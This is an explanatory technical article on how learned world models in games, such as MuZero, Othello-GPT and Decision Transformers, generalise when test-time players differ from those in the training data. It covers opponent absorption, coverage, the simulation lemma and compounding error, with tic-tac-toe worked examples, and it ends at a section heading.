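# How learned world models generalise when the players at test time differ from those who generated the training data

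## What is a learned world model, and what changes when the players change?

A learned world model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. Depending on its design, it predicts the next state of a game, the reward, the legal moves or the final outcome. Training fits the model to records of play, so anything it captures of the rules comes from those records rather than from a programmer. An agent can plan with the model by trying out moves in it before making them in the game. Researchers can also use it to estimate how well a player would do without running that player in the actual game.

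Records of play depend on who was playing. If the players were beginners, the data contain beginners' positions and replies, and a model trained on them may not predict well when experts play. Games are a good place to study this problem because researchers know the rules exactly and can compute perfect play in small games.

### The basic terms on one board

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible states, by the count in Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. A *state* is everything that matters for how the game can continue, which in tic-tac-toe is just the board. An *action* is a legal move. In the state below it is O's turn:

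```
X | O | X
--+---+--
  | O |
--+---+--
O | X | X
```

O has two actions. If O takes the right-hand square, it blocks X's column, X fills the last square, and the game is a draw. If O takes the left-hand square, X completes the column and wins.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). An O who picks at random gives each empty square probability ½, while a perfect O gives the blocking square probability 1. The *value* of a state is the expected result under stated policies for both players. If a win for X scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of this board to X is ½ against the random O and 0 against the perfect one. The board and rules are the same in both calculations and X has no choices left, so the difference comes entirely from O's policy. The *minimax value* is the result when both players play optimally, which is 0 here.

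The *visitation distribution* records how often each state and action occurs when given policies play. Suppose O blunders above and takes the left-hand square. Two players who choose every move at random reach the resulting board once in 630 games on average, and two perfect players never reach it. Ghosh gives a more extreme example, a fixed policy that wins if it can, blocks if it must, and otherwise prefers the centre and then the corners. When two copies of it play each other, every game is a draw and many states never occur. Although Ghosh calls the policy optimal, it has no defence against forks, and an X who opens in one corner and then takes the opposite one beats it. Ghosh also simulated players who mixed this policy with random moves. Even a million games did not cover the whole state space unless every move was random.

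In their tutorial on learning from recorded data, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole run of play τ as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, π is the policy for choosing moves, and T is the transition function, which encodes the rules. In a two-player game, π is the policy of whichever player is on turn. Changing the players changes the π factors but not d₀ or T.

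The *training policy*, also called the behaviour policy, is the policy or pair of policies that generated the training data. The *test policy*, or target policy, is the one under which the model's predictions are evaluated. A *policy shift* is a difference between the training and test policies while the rules of the game stay the same. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data contain the states and actions that the test policy reaches. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) observe that a model can sometimes fill gaps in coverage by generalising, but that this is not guaranteed.

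### Three kinds of model

A *sequence model* takes the transcript of a game and predicts the next move. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) described in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board, and players capture discs by outflanking them. Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The network received only the names of squares, in order, but a small second network could recover the board position from its internal activations. When Li and colleagues altered those activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later ran the task on seven language models and concluded that they also recover the board layout.

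In this line of work, "world model" means the network's internal representation of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) point out in *MetaOthello* that reinforcement learning uses the term for an explicit predictor of what happens next. The difference matters because a sequence model predicts moves that a player chose. In random games every legal move eventually appears, so predicting well comes close to knowing the rules. Experts avoid many legal moves, so a model can predict their play well while giving those moves almost no probability.

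A *dynamics model* explicitly predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Given the board above and O's block, it would return the same board with one more O on it. In games with several players, the designer has to decide whose moves the model takes as input. An *environment model* takes the moves of all players, so it only has to learn the rules. A *joint-system model* takes one player's moves and also has to predict how the others will reply.

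Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect at the same time, shows how much that decision matters. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict the next board. Their best model predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when it had every player's orders, and 20.8% when it had only one player's. The drop gives an idea of how much of the next board depends on other players' decisions. It was not caused by a policy shift, because the test games came from the same collection as the training games.

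*Value-equivalent models* do not have to predict states. The standard example is MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One network turns the board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes the hidden state and a candidate move and produces a reward and a new hidden state. A third predicts a policy and a value from the hidden state. In training, MuZero runs the model forward five moves and compares its predicted rewards, policies and values with the rewards that followed, the move probabilities from its own search, and the final result of the game, scored −1, 0 or +1. Training does not require the hidden state to encode the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

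Whether a model of this kind counts as correct depends on which policies are considered. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update calculates the value of a state from the reward and the values of the states that come next. In the tic-tac-toe example, if the set of policies contains only the perfect O, a model that returns nonsense after O's left-hand move still qualifies, because the perfect O never plays there. If the random O is added to the set, the model no longer qualifies. Grimm shows that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true model is left.

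MuZero trains on games its earlier versions played, so there is no reason to expect its model to be value equivalent for every policy. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in three single-player tasks and found that the model became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that collected the data.

### Changed players, changed rules, changed appearance

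A model can also fail because the game itself has changed, which is a separate problem from a change of players. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that labels such as "distributional shift" leave unclear which part of the interaction changed. They split one step of play into the starting state, observation, choice of action, transition and reward, and ask authors to name the part that changed.

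A *rule shift* changes the starting state, the transition or the reward. Chess960 is a mild case, in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order but the moves and the goal of checkmate stay the same. Horde is a harsher one, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to imitate the moves of the chess engine Stockfish in ordinary positions, then had it play standard chess and both variants. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. Its playing strength held up less well, and against five weakened engines it came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. This network is a policy and not a world model, but the result suggests that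 a network can still choose legal moves after a rule change that makes it worse at choosing good ones.

Some variants change the transition itself. In NoMidFlip, an Othello variant that Chawla and colleagues built, a move flips only the two outermost captured discs, so the same transcript can lead to a different board than in standard Othello.

An *appearance shift* changes how the game looks to the model but not the game itself. Chawla and colleagues made a version of Othello, called Iago, that scrambles the names of the squares and changes nothing else. They trained one network on both versions and compared the directions in its activations that encode each board. The similarity between the two sets of directions was about 0.03, where 1 means identical, but rose to 0.98 after a single rotation in each layer. The network had learned one game under two notations. However, it had trained on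 many examples of both, so the experiment doesn't test how a model performs on a notation absent from its training data.

In a policy shift, the rules, the goal and the notation stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distributional shift, because the mechanisms that generate the game are unchanged. In their scheme, a policy that reaches regions the dataset covers poorly has a data-coverage problem. They add that the classification of changes in other agents depends on whether one describes the game from a single player's side or jointly. From X's side, a stronger O looks just like a new transition function, because X makes the same move on the same board and finds a different board on its next turn.

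### The puzzle

T in the formula above does not depend on who is playing. A rook moves the same way for a beginner and a champion. A model that had the rules right in every state would therefore predict the next state equally well for any pair of players, and policy shift could not touch it. Given enough computation, a search through such a model would also find the minimax value of every position, even if the training data did not contain one good game. (Predictions of who will win are another matter. A value belongs to particular players, so no single number can be right for all of them.)

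Learned models fall short of this in two ways. They learn the opponent's habits as if these were rules. A joint-system model trained on games against the random O would predict the block half the time, whoever was playing O. They also predict badly in positions that the training players rarely reached, because they have few examples to learn from. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar, but with the strong and weak players swapped. The final MuZero models for Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, were generally less accurate on positions from the program's early, weak self-play than on positions from its recent games.

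In practice the shift is hard to avoid. Levine and colleagues list robotics, education and healthcare as fields where fresh data are expensive, and driving and healthcare as fields where collecting them is dangerous, so people train on existing logs. Random play easily produces large amounts of data, as with the 20 million Othello games. A program that learns by self-play first trains on its own early games. People then use the model to help find better moves than those in the data, or to evaluate players much stronger than those who produced the data.

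A world model can sometimes predict how well players outside its training data will perform. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a robot world model on the activity of a single autonomous play policy and used it to predict the success rates of 18 other policies. Each policy ran 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the model, and the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.88. This is good evidence that the model's predictions could separate better policies from worse ones, although individual predicted rates could still be wrong. The test also had no opponent trying to steer the robot into situations that the model predicted poorly.

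Collecting training data from the players one cares about is usually difficult because their strategy is unknown, and finding it is the reason for building the model. Smith and Wellman say that collecting this data would be easy if the target strategy were known.

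## Why does a model trained against a weak opponent misjudge a strong one?

A joint-system model never receives the opponent's move as input, so its predictions mix the rules with the training opponent's habits. We call this *absorption*.

### How absorption works

Suppose a player in state s chooses action a, and the opponent replies with b. With both moves as input, the transition function T(s′|s,a,b) gives the probability of each next state s′. Write the training opponent's policy as ν(b|s,a). (If both players move at the same time, ν does not depend on a.) In the records, reply b follows s and a with frequency ν(b|s,a), and s′ follows that reply with frequency T(s′|s,a,b). A model that receives only s and a, and that learns to match the frequencies in the data, converges on the sum over all replies:

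$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The same averaging applies to predicted rewards and results.

The formula correctly describes the game against ν. Against another opponent, it holds only where the change of opponent makes no difference, for instance where there is just one legal reply. A bigger network does not help, and neither does more data from games against ν, which only brings the model closer to P_ν. Absorption differs from errors due to missing data, which more games of the right kind can fix.

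### A safe move and a risky one

Suppose a player can choose between two moves. The safe move always leads to a draw, worth 0. After the risky move, the opponent has four possible replies. The player wins (+1) against three of them and loses (−1) against the fourth.

| | Random opponent | Optimal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0 | 0 |
| Risky move | ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5 | −1 |
| Better choice | Risky | Safe |

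A joint-system model trained on random replies estimates the risky move's value at 0.5. Against an optimal opponent the move is worth −1, so the estimate is off by 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A player who relies on this estimate chooses the risky move and loses a game that the safe move would have drawn.

If the training opponent finds the refuting reply with probability q, the risky move is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so the model prefers the right move only when q is above ½. An opponent who plays perfectly a fraction p of the time and otherwise at random has q = ¼ + ¾p, which reaches ½ at p = ⅓. The opponent therefore need not be very good for the model to choose correctly, but the model's estimate of the risky move would still be poor. At p = ⅓ it would value the move at 0, a full point above its true value against perfect play.

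A random opponent is also less likely to choose the refutation when it has more replies to choose from. If one of n replies refutes the risky move, the move's average value against random play is 1 − 2/n, which is 0.8 for ten replies and about 0.93 for thirty.

A model trained against a perfect opponent also misjudges a weak one. It would value the risky move at −1 even when the next opponent is a beginner who usually misses the refutation. In Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, Martin Gardner remarks that a machine may win more often with reckless play than with safe play, which tends to end in draws. A model that has learned the beginner's habits is the right one for someone who will only ever play that beginner.

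### Random and perfect tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has the same gap and is small enough to calculate exactly. If two random players keep filling the board even after someone has won, every order of the nine squares is equally likely. X ends up with five squares, which can happen in 126 ways. X alone has a row in 62 of them, O alone in 12, both in 36 and neither in 16. When both have a row, whoever completed one first wins, which is X in 936 of the 2,880 possible orders. X therefore wins (62 + 36 × 936/2,880)/126, or 58.5%, of games. O wins 28.8%, and 12.7% are draws. The US National Security Agency's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018) gives the same draw probability, 8/63.

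In tic-tac-toe, the empty board is worth about +0.30 to X when both players move at random, but its minimax value is 0. A model trained on random games would therefore overrate X's chances against a perfect opponent even before the first move.

An error in the opening value costs nothing by itself, because every opening move draws under perfect play. Later in the game it can cost the game. Here X has taken two opposite corners, O has the centre, and it is O's turn:

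```
X |   |  
--+---+--
  | O |  
--+---+--
  |   | X
```

If both players continue at random, O wins 53.3% of games and loses 36.7% after taking a corner, for a value to O of about +0.17. After taking an edge square O wins 50% and loses 40%, for a value of +0.10. A model that has learned these values prefers the corner. But the corner loses to a perfect X, who takes the last corner, blocks O's diagonal and threatens two rows at once. The edge draws. (The fixed policy that Ghosh called optimal makes the same mistake.)

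These values reflect random later moves by O as well as by X. If O plans its moves properly and only X plays randomly, the edge is worth 0.93 and the corner 0.80. The edge now correctly ranks above the corner, but both values are still far too high for a game against a perfect X. A model's estimates can therefore reflect the weakness of the player it advises as well as that of the opponent.

### Giving the model both players' moves

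The obvious remedy is to add the opponent's move to the model's input. In the safe-or-risky game, the records of random play already contain the refutation in about a quarter of the games that include the risky move. An environment model trained on them would learn four separate outcomes instead of one average, and a search through it would find the −1.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) built a system for two-player games with hidden information, such as poker. They argue that a learner who sees only one player's moves cannot separate the rules from the opponent's policy, a problem they call "policy-physics entanglement". Two different opponent moves may also lead to the same next state, which then does not reveal which move occurred. They concede that this ambiguity does not harm a model that only has to predict the next state. They also warn that a strong opponent can look for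 the moves where the model is most wrong. Their example is Battleship, in which players hide ships on a grid and guess where the other's ships are. A model trained from one player's seat might learn that past opponents' layouts tended to go with that player's own layout, and so predict ships where a new opponent has none.

NashDreamer extends DreamerV3, a single-player system that learns a compressed model of its environment and trains a policy on play that the model generates. NashDreamer's central network receives both players' moves and observations and predicts what each player will observe next, the legal moves, the reward and whether the game has ended. A separate network for each player summarises only what that player has seen and done, and the player's policy chooses moves from this summary. NashDreamer therefore needs both players' information only during training.

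Holeček and Lisý prove that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the model matches the game exactly and stays fixed, and the policy-learning method runs without error. They acknowledge that the working system only approximates these conditions. For example, its model keeps changing throughout training.

They tested the effect of the missing input in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the rewards for rounds involving one of the moves (paper in the main text, scissors in the appendix). They trained one model on both players' moves and another on only one player's. Both models learned the legal moves, when the game ended and what the players observed. The model trained on both players' moves also learned the rewards perfectly. The other model's average reward error settled near 1.0, in a game where no reward is larger than 2.

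That figure seems to come from predicting the reward from only one player's move. At equilibrium, the players choose the doubled move 20% of the time and the others 40% each, and every move earns zero on average. Zero is therefore the best prediction from one move alone, and the actual reward differs from it by 0.96 on average. An error of this size would remain even if the opponent never changed, because the reward depends on both moves. The test is good evidence that the model needs both moves to learn the payoffs, but it does not measure what happens when a model trained against one opponent meets another.

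Holeček and Lisý then used five games to compare NashDreamer with the same policy-learning methods running without a world model. These methods, RNaD and MMD, were both designed for games with hidden information. The score was exploitability, the total that players could gain by switching to a best response, so lower is better.

| Game | Result with NashDreamer's world model |
|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 5 cards (players bid cards for points) | Similar final level from substantially less real play |
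| Phantom tic-tac-toe (players cannot see each other's marks) | RNaD's final level after about a quarter of the real play |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 0.168, against 0.356 for RNaD alone |
| Battleship, 5×5 | 0.817, against 1.022 for MMD alone; no gain with RNaD |
| Leduc poker (six cards) | Worse with default settings; about level with replaying old games after tuning |

The scores for 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship are estimates from a limited search for best responses. NashDreamer needed fewer real moves than RNaD alone to reach a similar level, but roughly ten times as many moves when real and imagined ones are counted together.

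Giving the model the opponent's moves does not fix its errors in Leduc poker. The deal has 30 possible outcomes, and with default settings the model often failed to settle on which cards the players held. A tuned version did much better but could still deal both players the same card. The model had both players' moves, so the difficulty was the random deal. Only the rock-paper-scissors test removed the opponent's moves, so the five games show that the whole system can reduce the amount of real play needed, but not how much of that reduction came from including those moves.

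### When the opponent's moves are hidden

This remedy is easy to apply when the whole board is visible, because anyone can work out the opponent's move by comparing two successive positions, even in old game records. It fails when the records contain only one player's view and that view doesn't clearly reveal the opponent's moves. A network defender, for example, may see that a server has failed without seeing what the attacker did.

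The safe-or-risky game could have two versions. In one, an opponent picks among four replies to the risky move, one of which makes it fail. In the other, there is no opponent, and the risky move fails at random a quarter of the time. If the opponent picks at random and the records leave out the reply, both versions produce statistically identical data, so no learning method can tell them apart, however many records it has. Yet the risky move has a minimax value of −1 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) show more generally, in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, that a player who cannot observe the opponent's actions cannot learn the transition function even from infinitely many games.

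The records do identify P_ν, the game against the opponent who produced them. If that opponent stays the same, P_ν is enough to work out a best response. If the opponent may change, a player who can keep playing can instead adapt from results without learning the rules. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each state and adjusts its policy after each game. They prove that its regret, defined here as the total by which it falls short of the minimax value over K games, grows no faster than about K^(2/3). The average shortfall per game therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, the player can be confident of scoring about the minimax value or better without finding out what a perfect opponent would have played.

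A more ambitious goal is to do as well as the best single policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues show that the number of games this takes can grow exponentially with the length of each game. Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock, with one binary digit per step. The opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the player gets no useful feedback until the end and has to guess the whole combination. With 20 steps, there are about a million combinations.

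When the opponent is predictable, a learner can aim for more than the minimax value. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that becomes the best response if the opponent never changes. Regret is about √K against a fixed opponent and K^(2/3) in the worst case, with intermediate rates for opponents who change somewhat. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (November 2026) improved the rate to about √K under the same benchmark, even for an opponent who picks each policy after seeing the learner's. All of these guarantees depend on playing new games, so someone with only a fixed archive of one-sided records can still learn only P_ν.

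### Models conditioned on winning

Some sequence models choose moves through prediction alone. The best known, the Decision Transformer, trains on games labelled with their results. To get a good move, the user sets the label to a win and plays the move the model predicts. Winners tended to make that move, but some of them won only because their opponents blundered.

In the safe-or-risky game, conditioning on winning is worse than averaging. The safe move never wins, so every win in the records followed the risky one. A model conditioned on winning will therefore always choose the risky move, even if the training opponent refuted it 99 times in 100. The averaging model changes its preference at q = ½, whereas the conditioned model prefers the risky move as long as the records contain at least one win.

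Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* that a policy conditioned on a target will reach it if the opponent plays as the training opponent did in the games that reached that target. If the target is a win, those are the games in which the opponent played worst.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect in Connect Four, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, with the model moving first. The training data mixed near-random games with near-perfect ones. A Decision Transformer averaged 0.18 against an opponent who made the optimal move 30% of the time and otherwise played at random. Its average fell to −0.57 when the opponent was 70% optimal, and to −1 against perfect play. They also trained a version in which they replaced each game's actual result with the worst result the opponent could have forced using replies found in the data. This version averaged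 0.55 and 0.02 against the two weaker opponents, but still lost every game to the perfect opponent. In small games where the data covered every line of play, the same method found the optimal strategy.

Worst-case labels attribute every bad result to the opponent and treat every good one as within the player's control, which is wrong in games of chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which one move, if the opponent replies well, yields 5 with probability 90% and 15 with probability 10%, an average of 6. Other moves guarantee 8, but the earlier method can still choose this one because of the rare 15. Averaging over chance before taking the opponent's most damaging reply corrects the error. In five small games with uniformly random training data, the corrected method scored best against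 an optimal opponent. It requires knowing which part of each outcome was due to chance and which to the opponent.

A conditioned model can also copy the weakness of the player it imitates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a single-player game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, a heart first wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players who won, two thirds started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose the remaining diamonds if it started with one.

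Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining fixes this, converging to an optimal policy, if the initial policy gives every action some probability. Each round generates games with the current model and conditions the next model on the wins. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from ⅓ to ½, ⅔ and ⅘ over the next three rounds.

A small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and conditioned on winning scored 0.7125 when it moved first against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of fine-tuning on 10,000 of its own games raised this to 0.8325. That is still a modest score, because a random opponent has only one chance in six of blocking a threatened row, so a player who opens in the centre and then threatens a row wins five games in six on the next move.

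The gain may have a cause besides the one Douglas and colleagues propose. A list of every possible game gives each game equal weight, whereas under random play a particular five-move game is 24 times as likely as a particular nine-move game. Juul, in *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, counts 131,184 first-player wins among the 255,168 possible games, or 51.4%, compared with 58.5% under random play. The opponent in the original training data therefore misses quick wins more often than a random player would. Fine-tuning replaced those games with games against the random opponent from the test, so it changed both the opponent and the model's own play, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

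The convergence theorem assumes that the opponent is a fixed part of the environment. If training continues against random moves, the policy approaches the best response to random moves, but the theorem does not guarantee that this policy will play well against a perfect player.

### An air-hockey agent that knew one opponent

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) gives a larger-scale example. Two simulated robot arms play 15-minute matches, and each agent learns a DreamerV3 world model and trains its policy on imagined play. The world model is a joint-system model because it observes the position of the opponent's mallet but not the opponent's commands, so it has to predict where the mallet will go next.

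Orsula trained one agent only against a baseline player that the competition's organisers supplied. It beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. A second agent, with the same configuration, trained by self-play against a changing pool of earlier agents. When the two met, the first agent lost by an average of 14.3 goals to 0.7. Orsula had hoped that varied imagined play would prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents, but concluded that it had not.

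The scores do not show how much of this the world model caused, because an agent that practised against one opponent in a perfect simulator could also develop a style that works only against that opponent. But imagined play generated by a model of one opponent offers little chance to discover the problem.

The self-play agent also beat the baseline, but only by 6.1 to 0.2. It lost some of its advantage over a familiar weak player but did far better against a strong one. Its opponents came from a pool of up to 25 agents, including aggressive and defensive ones. Holeček and Lisý object that such a model still describes the game together with its past opponents. With a pool, the model learns a wider range of habits, but a new opponent may have others.

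## Why do errors grow in positions the training players rarely reached?

An environment model receives both players' moves, but it still learns the rules from a limited number of games. Strong players may keep playing towards positions that rarely appear in those games.

Suppose each player has four legal moves on every turn, and two strong players always follow the same line of six moves. Two players who choose moves uniformly at random follow that line once in 4⁶ = 4,096 games on average, so a set of 1,000 random games has about a 78% chance of not including it. It takes around 12,300 games to have a 95% chance of recording the line at least once. A twelve-move line comes up on average once in 16.8 million games.

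### How errors on single moves add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, relates a model's errors on single moves to its error about the value of a position. Published versions differ in their constants. The version below applies to a game of H moves that ends with a single result between −1 and +1, and it assumes that the model scores final positions correctly.

Let T be the real transition function, T̂ the learned one and π the pair of test policies. Imagine that the players make their first h moves in the real game and the rest inside the model, and call the expected result W_h. Then W₀ is the value that the model predicts, V̂, and W_H is the true value, V. The difference between them splits into H pieces:

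$$\hat V - V = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} (W_h - W_{h+1})$$

The games behind W_h and W_{h+1} differ in only one move. In both, the players reach a state s in the real game after h moves and choose an action a. The next state then comes from T̂ in one case and from T in the other, and the model handles everything after that. Therefore

$$\hat V - V = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(\hat T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

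Here d_h^π(s,a) is the probability that the test policies reach s after h moves and then choose a, and V̂_{h+1}(s′) is the value of s′ inside the model. The equation is exact. Even a large error adds nothing to the sum if it is in a position that the test policies never reach in the real game. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the error step by step in the same way, and *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the corresponding identity for endless tasks.

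To turn the equation into a bound, let ε(s,a) be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. In a game without chance, such as chess, this is the probability that the model predicts the wrong next position. Values lie between −1 and +1, so moving a share ε of the probability to the wrong states changes the expected value by at most 2ε. This gives

$$|\hat V - V| \le 2 \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi}}[\varepsilon(s,a)]$$

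Jiang's simpler bound is twice as large. The factor of two disappears if one measures values from the middle of their range, as Lobel and Parr (2024) do in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

The bound grows in proportion to H because the game gives a reward only once. If every move can earn between 0 and 1 point, the maximum total score also grows with H, and the bound becomes εH(H−1)/2 for an error of ε on every move. This explains why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic, while Jiang, who counts the maximum total score separately, calls it linear.

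### Compounding error

A *rollout* is a run of imagined moves in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. One wrong prediction can therefore spoil all the later ones. If a model is wrong with probability ε on each move, the chance of at least one error in H moves is 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

| Error per move | Chance of an error within 20 moves | Value error, by adding up | Value error, tighter bound |
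|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 88% | 4.00 | 1.76 |

No value error can exceed 2 on this scale, so the figure of 4.00 is useless. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to double counting, because simple addition keeps adding new errors after the model has already gone wrong. They track how much the real and predicted distributions overlap, and show that each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap. For a game with one final result, their argument gives a value error of at most 2(1 − (1 − ε)^H), provided that ε limits the error in every position and not just on average. A model can reach this bound if, for example, the real position is a certain win but the model predicts a 1% chance on each move of jumping to a position that is lost for good.

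Errors can grow faster when states are continuous, such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an accumulated error of roughly εL^H/(L − 1), where ε is the error per step, H is the number of steps, and L is the factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If L is 1.2, an error of 0.01 per step can reach about 1.9 after 20 steps.

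Jiang asks why learned models have a bad reputation for compounding error when the theory predicts only linear growth. One explanation is that this prediction depends on the model giving little probability to wrong states, whereas many systems train a model to output a single state that is numerically close to the right one. A predicted Othello board with 63 of 64 squares correct is numerically close, but it is the wrong position and may have a different winner. It may also be a position that no real game can produce, in which case the training data contain nothing like it.

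Prediction errors still compound in practice. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) ran recorded sequences of 100 robot actions through three world models. The predictions were of similar quality at first, but by step 100 those of one baseline model were severely corrupted in all three sequences shown. The paper's own model degraded least. Because the actions came from the recordings, the replay introduced no new policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

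Long rollouts can still be useful. The 2022 survey notes that some methods kept rollouts below ten steps because of compounding error. In the 2026 robot experiments, however, longer rollouts produced better policies within the range tested, possibly because they more often reached a success from which the policy could learn.

### From training error to test error

The simulation lemma weights errors by the visitation distribution of the test policies. Training can only reduce errors weighted by the visitation distribution of the training policies, d_h^D. The *concentrability coefficient*, also called the density ratio, converts one into the other:

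$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{D}(s,a)}$$

No combination of state and action is more than C times as common under the test policies as in the training distribution. The average error under the test policies is therefore at most C times the average error in training, and

$$|\hat V - V| \le 2C \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{D}}[\varepsilon(s,a)]$$

C is 1 when the training and test policies are the same, and 4,096 in the six-move example. A model that is wrong only on the last move of that line has an error rate of 0.024% on sixth moves under random play, which is easy to miss in a training report. In games between the two strong players, it gets the sixth move wrong every time.

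Tic-tac-toe has a similar ratio. If two perfect players always play the same drawn game, random players reach its board after five moves once in 1,260 games, and then choose the perfect players' next move from the four available a quarter of the time. This makes C equal to 5,040, and no other move in the game has a higher ratio. Random players produce the complete sequence of nine moves in only one game in 362,880, but they reach its individual positions more often because many different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

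C is infinite if the test policies reach even one combination of state and action that the training policies never produce. This can happen with strong training players, because data from two players without any randomness may never cover a beginner's mistakes. For example, suppose the data come from two copies of Ghosh's fixed tic-tac-toe policy. If a beginner then plays one of those copies and reaches a board missing from the data, C is infinite. Random play cannot make C infinite in a finite game, because every legal sequence has some probability, but random data may need an enormous number of games to cover perfect play.

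*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the coefficient for the optimal policy is infinite, the data alone cannot support consistent improvement. This result is for learning without further assumptions, so a learner that knows, for example, that the same rules apply all over the board may still do well.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between covering the optimal policy and covering every policy. A single player can sometimes learn to play well with only the former, if the method is cautious about moves it has rarely seen. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples such a method needs grows in proportion to C. (Finding an equilibrium between two players requires wider coverage.)

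### When training checks only rewards

These conversions assume that training checks the predicted next state, which MuZero's training does not. Jiang studies a simplified version of that training, in which the model replays a recorded sequence of moves and only the predicted rewards have to match the recorded ones. He constructs games without chance in which C is at most 2, yet the number of games needed to detect a wrong model can grow exponentially with game length. This kind of training depends on how often whole sequences of moves occur, so in the tic-tac-toe example the relevant figure would be closer to 362,880 than to 5,040.

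If the game involves chance, training on rewards can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. In another of Jiang's examples, a coin toss leads to state A or state C. Moving left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and moving right earns the reverse. In the wrong model, the toss always leads to a state B, where both moves earn ½.

When the true model replays a recorded move, it samples a new coin toss, which matches the recorded toss only half the time, so its average squared error is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, which gives a squared error of only ¼, so minimising squared error selects the wrong model. A player who moves at random gets an average reward of ½ in both models, so the wrong model's mistake shows only when the policy changes. A player who looks at the state and picks the rewarded move gets a reward of 1 in the real game, but the wrong model still predicts ½.

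Jiang's simplified training leaves out MuZero's policy and value targets. His examples therefore show that predicting rewards is not enough by itself, but they do not show that MuZero fails on the same games.

### A separate term for each opponent

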